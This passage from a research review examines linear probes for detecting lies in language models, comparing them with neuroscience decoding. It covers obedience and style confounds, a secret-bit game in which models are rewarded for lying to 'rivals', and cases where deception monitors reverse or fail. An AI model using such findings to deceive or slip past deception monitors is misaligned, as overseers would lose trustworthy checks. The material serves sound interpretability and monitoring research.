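If every false answer comes with a persona prompt and every true answer with the default one, the prompt alone reveals the label. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. Finally, they made truth conflict with obedience. The model had to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

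| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
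| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All of these probes look usable in the first column, but in the last column every probe except the new one ranks obedient falsehoods as more honest than disobedient truths. Instruction pairs may encourage this because the facts in them are true, so stating them obeys the honest instruction and disobeys the dishonest one. Honesty labels then match obedience labels, at least as far as the model can tell how the sentence will end.

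Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on facts in three formats: affirmative statements, negated statements, and yes-or-no questions that the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly. For the questions, the training set included both the obedient wrong answer and the disobedient right one. This design varies truth and obedience separately, as a neuroscientist would cross two task variables. It also explains the perfect score in the last column, since the training data included the same conflict.

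The persona results are more informative because the training data included no personas. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models, whether the two answers followed different prompts or the same persona prompt. But obedience is probably not the only confound. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly when truth conflicted with obedience, probability or a persona's private belief, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

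### Choosing directions before fitting the probe

If a probe relies on features specific to its training set, one remedy is to remove those features before training. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on Roleplaying and tested on sandbagging and on two insider-trading datasets, in which the model either reports its trade to a manager or answers a follow-up question about it. The procedure was:

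1. Average the activity over each reply and rescale each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. Find the 100 principal components of the training data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activity varies most.
3. For each component, show a language model the eight training examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. Ask it to describe the difference and rate from 1 to 10 how well this difference would carry over to other settings.
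4. Do the rating twice and keep the components that got the highest rating both times. There were 19.
5. Project the training data onto these components and fit an ordinary logistic regression.

The researchers compared this with a probe trained on the full activity. They also estimated an upper limit by repeatedly selecting the component that most improved the score on labelled examples from the test dataset, though they still trained the probe's weights only on Roleplaying.

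| Test dataset | Full activity | 19 selected components | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Selection closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit for insider-trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging. On the follow-up question, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

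The upper limit shows that Roleplaying contains enough information to train a much better probe for these datasets. The difficulty is finding the right components without labels from the new setting. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activity. Choosing components by the language model's ratings did help, and those components did better than both the 19 with the most variance and the 81 rejected ones. But Yoo and Skapars did not compare them with random sets of 19, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from which components were chosen and how much from using fewer dimensions.

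Results for transfer from role-play to sandbagging are also unstable. In *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, five probes trained on role-play all had AUROCs below 0.5 on sandbagging. Reversing their signs raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but choosing the right sign for a new dataset requires labelled examples from it. Yoo and Skapars' probe was slightly above chance on the same transfer without reversal.

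### Separate directions for persona and knowledge

Another remedy avoids labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from role-play, in which a model played 12 deceptive roles, such as a cover-up operator, and 13 honest ones, such as a fact checker. Each role answered 30 questions under five versions of its prompt. A second model judged how well each reply fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the first model's activity over the replies that fitted clearly. They then subtracted the average for honest roles from the average for deceptive ones to get the persona direction.

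The knowledge direction is the model's average activity on 60 questions it could answer minus its average activity on 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same inserted reply follows every question, a denial of knowing the answer, which is false only when the model does know. Because the reply is identical in both sets, its wording can't produce the difference. The combined detector divides each direction's score by its standard deviation on ordinary chat and adds the two results.

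In Llama-3.3-70B, the persona direction averaged 0.899 over five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer. Adding the knowledge direction gave 0.906, which was not a clear improvement. The researchers also built comparison directions by dividing randomly chosen roles into two groups, and 97.5% of these averaged 0.814 or less. The persona direction therefore passed a test similar to the geometric null model for CCGP. But it failed in Qwen2.5-72B, averaging 0.441.

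The two directions differ most when lies and honest answers have identical wording. In Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest answers in the knowledge-denial set consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these, the persona direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions (up to 0.733). The knowledge direction scored 0.793, above that range, although its 95% interval (0.728 to 0.852) slightly overlaps it. This result was clearer in Mistral (0.840, with random directions up to 0.755), marginal in Qwen and absent in Gemma. Since the lies and honest answers respond to different questions, the knowledge direction may partly reflect the questions rather than the model's knowledge.

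The team ran a harder test on the eight datasets it could use from an outside competition. The combined detector averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th of 30 entries. The probe trained on instruction pairs averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth. The separate directions thus help show what a detector responds to, but they are not yet better detectors in general.

### More varied training data

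Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. In the 27B model, the average AUROC fell close to chance. After Kumar added texts in several styles to the training data, the average AUROC on styles the probes had not seen recovered to between 0.979 and 0.983. Probes had also seemed to get worse as models grew, which Kumar attributes to the same narrow training data.

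This is the largest improvement among the remedies, but it concerns style, and a probe that tolerates new styles may still fail on new kinds of deception. In *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, Kumar tested probes across domains and found AUROCs as low as 0.147. A mismatch between layers did not explain these failures.

Liu, Chen and colleagues had earlier applied the same idea to truth in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). Probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well across tasks, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026).

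### One deception variable or several

These results allow two readings. One is that models have no single variable for deception, only several that go by the same name. The other is that there is a common variable but narrow training sets fail to isolate it. The polarity model suggests a way to compare them. Suppose the direction that separates lies from honest answers in dataset k is

$$d_k=t_0+t_k$$

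where t<sub>0</sub> is common to all datasets and t<sub>k</sub> is specific to one. A probe trained on dataset k can't separate the two parts. On the first reading t<sub>0</sub> is zero or very short, and on the second it is long enough to be useful.

Training a probe on several datasets averages out the specific parts of its direction. If the specific parts are at right angles to each other and to t<sub>0</sub>, and twice as long as t<sub>0</sub>, then a probe direction from one dataset has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction in a new dataset. Averaging the direction over 16 datasets raises the cosine to 0.4. Even unlimited datasets would raise it only to 0.45, because the direction in the new dataset still has its own specific part. More varied data should therefore help if t<sub>0</sub> exists, up to a limit set by the length of t<sub>0</sub> relative to the specific parts.

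Ying and colleagues argue for a position between the two readings, that some truth directions are general, some are shared by a few domains, and some are specific to one. They trained a separate probe in Llama-3.3-70B on each of five kinds of statement, which were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on a dataset in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all of these datasets did well on every one. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists, even though probes trained on one dataset may miss it.

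This conclusion needs stronger evidence. The combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie, so its score on held-out examples doesn't test whether it works on a new kind. A single probe can work on several datasets that have no direction in common by adding up their separate directions. Suppose eight datasets have perpendicular directions, and in each dataset the average activity for the two classes lies 5 standard deviations of noise on either side of the midpoint. The sum of the eight directions would have an AUROC of 0.99 on each dataset, but 0.5 on a ninth dataset whose direction is perpendicular to the other eight. Ying and colleagues mention such a sum as a possible reason why their general direction failed to steer the model toward correct answers.

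In the dataset with the dishonest person, a true statement is labeled a lie because it goes against what the user expects. A perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of zero on that dataset, so a probe that classifies all the datasets correctly can't be detecting literal truth alone.

The researchers also found that the geometry of two probes almost perfectly predicts transfer between their datasets. They used a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data:

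$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> are the weights of the probes trained on the two datasets, and the test data come from dataset B. This measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect there, its scores are close to the true labels, so the formula roughly measures how well probe A's scores match those labels, which is much the same thing that AUROC measures. Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point. The weighted cosine describes transfer well, but it can't predict how a probe will do in a setting with no labelled lies.

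Leaving out a whole dataset gives better evidence for a common part. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on one of six datasets and tested them on the others, the average AUROC was 0.732. Training on five datasets together and testing on the sixth raised it to 0.850. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the knowledge-denial set, without which the average was 0.915. A sum of unrelated directions would not explain the improvement from training on more datasets, so at least in Llama-3.3-70B, these datasets seem to share something that a linear probe can use. That could be obedience or some other confound rather than deception.

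Natarajan and colleagues' results also contain evidence that different probes detect something in common. The scores from six of their targeted probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. Many probes did well on several types of artificial deception, whether or not they matched the type. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

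Training can also change how much the directions have in common. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the 70B model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all except ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 after. Researchers may therefore need to measure a probe's range again for each new version of a model.

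The best way to build a monitor depends on which reading is right. If there is a useful common part, it is best to focus on building a training set that varies everything except deception. If there isn't, the monitor needs a separate probe for each kind of deception, and every probe adds false alarms. With 16 independent probes that each flag 1% of innocent replies, about 15% of innocent replies would set off at least one. Keeping the total at 1% would require each probe to flag only about 0.06%, and at that threshold it would miss many more lies. Correlated probes would raise fewer separate alarms, but only because they partly detect the same thing.

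## Experiments in which the training labels fit two variables

When a probe fails to transfer between datasets like those in the previous section, a controlled experiment can narrow down what it was detecting. The researcher picks two variables that fit the training labels equally well, then tests the probe on cases where the two predict different labels. Brain researchers ran into this problem early, because a decoder can easily pick up something that accompanies the variable of interest, such as task difficulty or a planned hand movement.

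### Confounds in brain decoding

*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines a confound as a variable that isn't of primary interest but correlates with the decoded variable and affects the brain data. Its main example is a decoder that predicts a person's gender from a structural brain scan. The space inside the skull is about 15% larger in men on average, so the decoder may use size and ignore the local differences that interest the researcher.

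Confounds matter less if the only goal is prediction. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, describe a 2006 competition to predict viewers' ratings of film scenes from their brain scans. The winners were data scientists who said they knew little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier used lay in the ventricles, which contain fluid and no neurons, so it may have relied on head motion. Researchers could therefore learn little from it about how the brain works. Hebart and Baker recommend using such signals for prediction if they are present in all relevant datasets, but the designer of a deception monitor can't check that condition in advance.

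Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) show in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* how a confound can produce a false finding. They scanned people applying different rules for responding to stimuli. The current rule seemed to be decodable from activity in the prefrontal cortex, although a conventional comparison of average activation showed no difference. When they controlled for differences in reaction time between the rules, the decoding result disappeared.

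The conventional comparison avoids this error because individual differences cancel out across the group. Suppose ten people find rule A harder and ten find rule B harder, and the harder rule raises a voxel's activity by one standard deviation of the noise. The average difference between A and B across all 20 is zero. But a decoder trained separately on each person learns which rule that person finds harder, and its accuracy is 0.69 for all 20. These accuracies don't cancel out, because accuracy doesn't depend on which rule produced more activity. Woolgar, Golland and Bode, in a reply to Todd and colleagues, call such statistics "directionless". Discover Magazine quotes Todd and colleagues as limiting their concern to claims that a brain region represents something, not claims that its activity predicts behavior.

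Crossing the variables in the task design prevents confounds that the researcher can control. In the button task, each context includes as many "release" conditions as "hold" conditions. A decoder that used only the planned movement would therefore identify the context correctly half the time, which is chance.

Researchers can't cross reaction time in advance because they only learn it during the experiment. Snoek and colleagues tested two corrections that researchers apply afterwards, and found that both can introduce errors. Dropping data until the confound is balanced makes accuracy too high, because the dropped examples tend to be the hard ones. Using regression to subtract the confound's effect from the whole dataset makes accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance, because it leaves voxels less correlated with the labels than they would be by chance. If a voxel's overall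 correlation is almost exactly zero, a positive correlation in the training data implies a negative one in the test data. This second bias disappeared when they ran the regression separately within each round of cross-validation.

### A bit for an ally and its opposite for a rival

In the secret-bit game from the first section, Jayabahu made two candidate labels match exactly during training. The system prompt gives the bit, for example as an access flag set to 1. The user asks for the bit's value and claims to be either an ally, who should hear the truth, or a rival, who should hear the opposite. In the main version, the user also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. The code changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

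| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains one probe for the true bit and another for the prescribed answer, using only ally trials. Both probes are trained on the same activations and labels, so training produces the same probe twice. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Testing on new ally trials can't show which variable the probe reads, because the labels are the same there too.

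On rival trials, the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to one. Let s<sub>1</sub> be its score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s<sub>0</sub> its score on one where the bit is 0. The AUROC for truth is the probability that s<sub>1</sub> is higher. For the prescribed answer, the trials where the bit is 0 are the positive examples, so the AUROC is the probability that s<sub>0</sub> is higher. If we count a tie as half for each,

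$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=P(s_1>s_0)+P(s_0>s_1)=1$$

A truth probe that scores 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.994. The two scores summed to 1 in all 751 combinations of model and layer that Jayabahu checked. This only confirms that the code works, since the sum follows from the labels.

### The same activations with two training sets

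Jayabahu taught some models the game with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others simply received an instruction to lie to rivals. For each model, one probe learned the true bit from about 350 ally trials and another from 700 trials with both roles. Both were then tested on the same 150 or so new rival trials. These are their AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer:

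| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Probe trained on both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

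The bit was still present in Gemma's activations when the ally-trained probe scored 0.006, since the other probe read it perfectly from the same activations. The low score alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence that Gemma had learned to hide the truth. The bit was readable by layer 4 and remained so through layer 42. The ally-trained probe also worked on rival trials in earlier layers and began to fail only around layer 24. The later layers prepare the model's output, so the answer the model is about to give may simply become more prominent there. If role replaces reward in the theory section's four-point example, the interaction axis would carry the prescribed answer, and the probe reverses when that axis is stronger than the truth axis.

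In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the final-layer weights of the probe trained on both roles and those of the ally-trained probe was between 0.53 and 0.59. The probe trained on both roles is therefore not just the ally-trained probe with its sign flipped, which would give a cosine of −1. It also can't be combining the prescribed answer with the role, because truth is the exclusive-or of these two and a linear probe can't compute it from them alone.

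The last two rows of the table show that aliasing doesn't always make a probe reverse. These models told allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. The prescribed answer to rivals was still the opposite of the truth, yet the ally-trained probe mostly followed the truth. This may be because the probe reads a mixture of the true bit and the answer the model is about to give. On rival trials these two models' answers never vary, so only the true bit affects the ranking. Scoring the probe against the model's actual answers on trials where they differ from the prescribed ones would test this explanation, but Jayabahu did not report that comparison.

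### When a score is below chance

A score slightly below 0.5 may be noise. With 75 trials of each kind, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a score of 0.42 would not be unusual. Scores can also vary between runs. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with instructions to lie, three random seeds gave 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531. The analysis can also push scores below chance, as whole-dataset regression does in brain imaging.

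If none of this explains the score, the probe is probably reading something whose relation to the label reverses between training and test. This happens with negated statements in the polarity model and with the unchosen prey in the human hippocampus. A reversed score is poor evidence that the model erased the bit, because after erasure even a probe trained on labelled rival trials would have an AUROC of about 0.5. It also isn't evidence that the model is hiding anything, because it appears whenever the coming answer is false and dominates the probe's score.

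Jayabahu cites two reports of below-chance scores for deception probes, 0.376 after reinforcement learning and 0.374 for prompted deception, but doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused either. To show that it did, researchers would need to test those probes on cases where the candidate labels disagree.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 when the model had learned to deceive through rewards and at least 0.985 when it was following an instruction. This difference may have come from how reliably the models lied, rather than from reward training teaching the model to conceal the truth. The instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time, and when Jayabahu compared eight pairs of other models that played the game perfectly under both methods, the probe scored 0.000 in all of them.

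### Limits of the comparison

The probe trained on both roles had twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. More ally trials alone would probably not have helped, since the labels agree on all of them. More importantly, this probe was trained on labelled examples of the situation in which it was tested, so a perfect score shows only that the bit is linearly readable on rival trials. Jayabahu did not keep the probe's test scores on ally trials, so the result doesn't establish that one set of weights can decode the truth in both roles. The method also requires labelled deceptive examples, which are hard to get.

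The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. To test this, Jayabahu used prompts that give the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q". Other prompts reverse the rule, so the model has to combine the rule with the comparison. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both roles was at chance through layer 16 but perfect by layer 24. This delay suggests the probe was reading something the model had worked out, although a probe might also do part of the comparison itself.

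The queue task supports the main result less strongly. The Gemma model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and the ally-trained probe fell no lower than 0.374. Three attempts to teach models this version through rewards failed. All versions have single-token answers, so it is unclear how far the results apply to long deceptive replies.

The queue task also produced a second case of aliasing, unrelated to lying. When every training prompt used the "more than" rule, the bit always matched which of the two numbers was larger. At layers 16 and 20, a probe trained on these prompts had an AUROC of 0.000 on prompts with the opposite rule.

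### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to know whether a prompt or a round of training has changed what a model represents. They can train a new probe in each condition (a refitted probe) or train one probe and apply it in every condition (a frozen probe). Jayabahu compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts, which ranged from a hint that revealing the bit may be unwise to an order to always lie to rivals. The model's weights never changed. Jayabahu trained the frozen probe on ally trials under a fifteenth prompt.

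| Probe | Lowest AUROC on rival trials | Highest AUROC on rival trials |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted on ally trials for each prompt | 0.080 | 1.000 |
| Frozen | 0.875 | 1.000 |

The refitted scores suggest that some prompts reverse how the model represents the truth, but the frozen probe never reversed. The first section described two probes that disagreed about the same rival conversations. They were the refitted and frozen probes for one of these prompts. The model's behavior doesn't explain the spread in the refitted scores. Under two of the prompts, it lied to rivals about equally often (80.3% and 80.5%), yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

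The training labels fit both variables each time a probe is refitted, so a small change in the activations may be enough to switch which variable the probe tracks. The activations did change between prompts, and from layer 16 onward they changed more on rival trials than on ally trials. Refitting can't separate this change from the change in the probe.

A frozen probe's score is misleading when the variable is still readable but along a different direction. Jayabahu trained a probe on both roles in the version that states the bit and applied it unchanged to the queue task. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted on the queue task reached 1.000 by layer 24. Someone with only the frozen score might have concluded that the model didn't represent the answer. The result may depend on which condition supplies the frozen probe, and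 Jayabahu tried only one reference prompt.

A frozen probe's score in the new condition predicts how well a monitor would work if a developer deployed it without retraining. Refitting the probe on labelled examples from that condition shows whether the information is available there at all.

### The better readout was the weaker lever

Researchers can use a probe's direction to steer a model by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream as the model runs. Jayabahu tested both probes' directions this way at layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model and counted how often it told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. The rate was 41.9% without steering. Over a range of positive and negative multiples, it stayed between 36.5% and 52.4% with the direction trained on both roles, but ranged from 16.1% to 92.9% with the ally-trained direction. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, steering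 with the better readout's direction changed at most 2 answers in 1,000.

This makes sense if the ally-trained direction contains more of the answer the model is about to give, because changing the answer should affect behavior more than changing a record of the fact. Results from other layers are partly consistent with this. At layers 8 and 16, the two directions were nearly identical (cosines above 0.98) and had similar effects. At layer 24 they were less similar, and the ally-trained direction again had the stronger effect. At layer 40 they differed most, but neither had much effect, perhaps because few layers remained for the change to influence.

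The experiment can't show which variable the model uses. Jayabahu added the same push on every trial, whatever the true bit was. A push toward answering "1" makes the model more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0, even if it doesn't act on any representation of truth. The models already gave mostly false answers when the bit was 0, so their truthfulness had little room to fall. In the queue task, where it had room, the ally-trained direction usually raised the rate of truthful answers for one bit value and lowered it for the other, as a push toward one answer would.

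### What control tasks can and can't detect

The random-label check from the first section, known as a control task, addresses a different problem, which is that a probe may memorize the labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls don't look like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best model for the control therefore memorizes each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words.

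Neither version of this check would detect perfect aliasing. Truth and the prescribed answer are both real properties of a trial, and the model needs both to play the game, so a probe can read either one without memorizing anything. To tell them apart, the researcher needs examples in which they differ. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes such a test for grammar probes, which might detect probable sentences rather than grammatical ones. Its training set pairs improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe that relies on probability should fail to recognize grammaticality in new sentences.

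### Correct answers and answers the model believes

Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct face a similar ambiguity, because models usually judge their own correct answers to be correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated correctness from the model's own judgement in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about mathematics and film actors, with eight attempts at each question. When a question received both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each one. The analysis used only questions where the model was fairly confident in both judgements. The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

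Lu first built an ordinary correctness probe by subtracting the average activity for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, using activity recorded before the model was asked for its judgement. Lu then tested the probe on the other subject. In all eight tests, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874. A monitor built this way would tend to miss the errors that the model is confident about.

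Lu then estimated a separate direction for each variable by averaging over both values of the other. The self-judgement direction transferred between subjects in every case, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored between 0.167 and 0.441, so it tended to rank the conflicting cases in reverse. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of questions.

Averaging removes the confound from the estimate of each direction, but it doesn't put the directions at right angles. Let u be the change in average activity when an answer is correct instead of wrong, and w the change when the model endorses it instead of rejecting it. Correct but rejected answers then differ from wrong but endorsed ones by u − w. A probe that uses u as its weights gives them an average score difference of

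$$u\cdot(u-w)=\lVert u\rVert^2-u\cdot w$$

The ranking reverses if w's component along u is larger than ‖u‖. For example, if w is three times as long as u and their cosine is 0.5, the difference is −0.5‖u‖². Correctness may still be readable even though this probe fails, because a classifier trained on all four kinds of answer could learn weights perpendicular to w and use the part of u that is also perpendicular to w. Lu's study doesn't test correctness predictors adapted to each task, so it doesn't show whether such a classifier would work.

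### Checks for a tester

Most of the following checks come from Jayabahu's recommendations and the experiments behind them.

1. List the other variables that could explain the labels, and measure how often each agrees with the intended one. For a probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, the instruction agrees with actual lying at a rate of ½[(1 − h) + d], where h and d are the model's rates of lying under the two instructions. On rival trials, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives 78.5%.

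2. Collect enough cases in which the labels disagree. To expect 25 of them, a tester needs 100 trials if the labels agree 75% of the time and 500 if they agree 95% of the time. If they always agree, more trials of the same kind won't help and the tester has to change the task.

3. Score the same probe against each candidate label on those cases. When Jayabahu tested whether instruction probes could tell lies from truthful answers under deceptive instructions, the final-layer AUROC was 0.607 with one wording left out of training and 0.080 with another. A single wording would have given a misleading answer.

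4. Break down the model's behavior by the true answer and by role. A deception rate near 50% can come from a model that gives every rival the same reply, and a rate of 100% from one that lies to allies as well.

5. Change the output symbols from trial to trial, so that the probe can't succeed by predicting the next letter. When comparing models, choose token positions by their function, because the third token from the end may be part of a header in one chat format and part of the question in another.

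6. Report frozen and refitted scores side by side, for every layer and several training runs. If they disagree, compare the activations directly before concluding that the model's representation has changed.

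## Interventions: whether the system uses what a decoder reads

Suppose two neurons signal the context perfectly in every condition, but the brain area that selects the action receives input only from the second. A decoder that reads the first neuron would have a CCGP of 1, yet silencing that neuron would not change the animal's behavior. A decoder that generalizes shows that the activity is in a format a linear readout could use. Comparing correct trials with errors gives only indirect evidence that the brain does use it. A more direct test is to change the activity and see whether behavior changes.

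### The argument against inferring use from decoding

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the decoder's dictum. If the brain represents a variable in the activity of many neurons, some later stage must be able to read it out. A linear classifier roughly approximates what a downstream neuron could compute. So if a linear classifier can read the variable, the brain can too, and the activity represents it.

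They reject the last step because a classifier can use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, while a downstream area is limited to its existing connections. So the area with the best decoding accuracy isn't necessarily the one that matters. In one brain-imaging study they cite, classifiers for visual motion were 86% accurate in the primary visual cortex but only 65% in V5/MT, an area specialized for motion.

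Predicting behavior from the decoder also doesn't show that the brain uses what the decoder reads, because an area can carry a signal that only correlates with the one the brain uses. Ritchie and colleagues instead recommend using the arrangement of activity, together with a psychological model, to predict behavior in detail. In two studies, people responded faster to objects whose activity patterns lay further from the classifier's boundary. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, but an unused copy of the relevant activity would show the same relationship.

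One possible reply uses the definition in Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), which says that activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions that use it to produce successful behavior. Under this definition, decoding is only a first step, and experiments must still test whether downstream regions use the information. Cross-condition tests also answer part of the objection, because a decoder that relies on an accidental feature of its training conditions should fail in conditions without that feature. They don't help if the feature is present in every condition, as a large-scale bias in the map of the visual field could be.

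### Blocking the output of the cerebellum

In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets. On some trials, an exoskeleton pushed the arm sideways in proportion to its speed, and the monkeys had to learn to compensate for this force field. The researchers could also block signals from the cerebellum by stimulating its output pathway 130 times per second. The monkeys still learned with these signals blocked, but their sensitivity to errors fell by 22%.

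The researchers measured CCGP in the motor cortex in the 200 milliseconds before the signal to move, using only trials without the force field. For example, they trained a decoder to distinguish the top-left target from the top-right one and tested it on the two bottom targets. Under the block, CCGP fell and dimensionality rose. Their dimensionality measure would be 2 if the average activity for the eight targets lay on a plane and 7 if the averages were unrelated. It was already above 5 without the block.

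The size of the fall in CCGP is uncertain. The comparison includes only pairs of dichotomies with a CCGP above 0.7 without the block, and this selection alone can produce a fall. If the true CCGP were 0.7 in both conditions and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the selected pairs would average 0.78 without the block and 0.70 with it. The block also weakened the neurons' task-related changes in firing, which lowers CCGP even if the arrangement keeps its shape.

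The researchers also tested one monkey's behavior. While the monkey was learning to compensate for the force at one target, they occasionally presented a target 45 degrees to the side. Late in learning, the compensation carried over less well to the side target under the block (p = 0.022). But the block also made movements more variable, and more variable movements would look like poorer generalization because the researchers measured how far each test movement's deviation was from a typical learning curve.

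The study therefore gives some evidence that cerebellar output affects both the geometry of cortical activity and behavior. It doesn't show that the change in geometry caused the change in behavior, because the block may have affected behavior through other brain areas. Also, the neural measurement tests whether target location generalizes, while the behavioral one tests whether compensation for a force does.

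### Stimulating along a decoded direction

Researchers can come closer to testing a decoder by stimulating the neurons it relies on. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025) did this in mice that pushed or pulled an immobile joystick. They imaged neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in movement, and trained a linear decoder to distinguish pushes from pulls. For each action, they picked the 4 to 11 neurons with the largest weights and activated them with light as soon as the mouse began a new push or pull.

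Stimulating the "pull" neurons during a pull increased its force, but stimulating the "push" neurons did not. During a push, only stimulating the "push" neurons increased the force. A general boost to movement would not produce this pattern, so the decoder had identified neurons that can influence specific actions. However, the mouse had already chosen and begun the action, so the experiment doesn't show that these neurons affect the choice.

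The evidence about choice is mixed. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, fitted recurrent networks to recordings of 7,884 neurons in the mouse motor cortex. In the task, a tone signalled whether the mouse should lick left or right after a 1.2-second delay. When the researchers pushed a network's activity along the direction that best separated the two choices, the effect mostly died away unless the push came late in the delay. Pushes along some other directions flipped the network's choice, though each accounted for only 1–4% of the variance.

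A simple linear system shows how this can happen. Let c be the activity along the decoded choice direction and r the activity along another direction at right angles to it, with

$$c_{t+1}=0.5\,c_t+2\,r_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=0.5\,r_t$$

A push of 1 along c shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the next three steps, while a push of 1 along r raises c by 2, 2 and 1.5 over the same steps. If r is about the same before left and right choices, a decoder gives r little weight, even though intervening on r is more effective than intervening on c.

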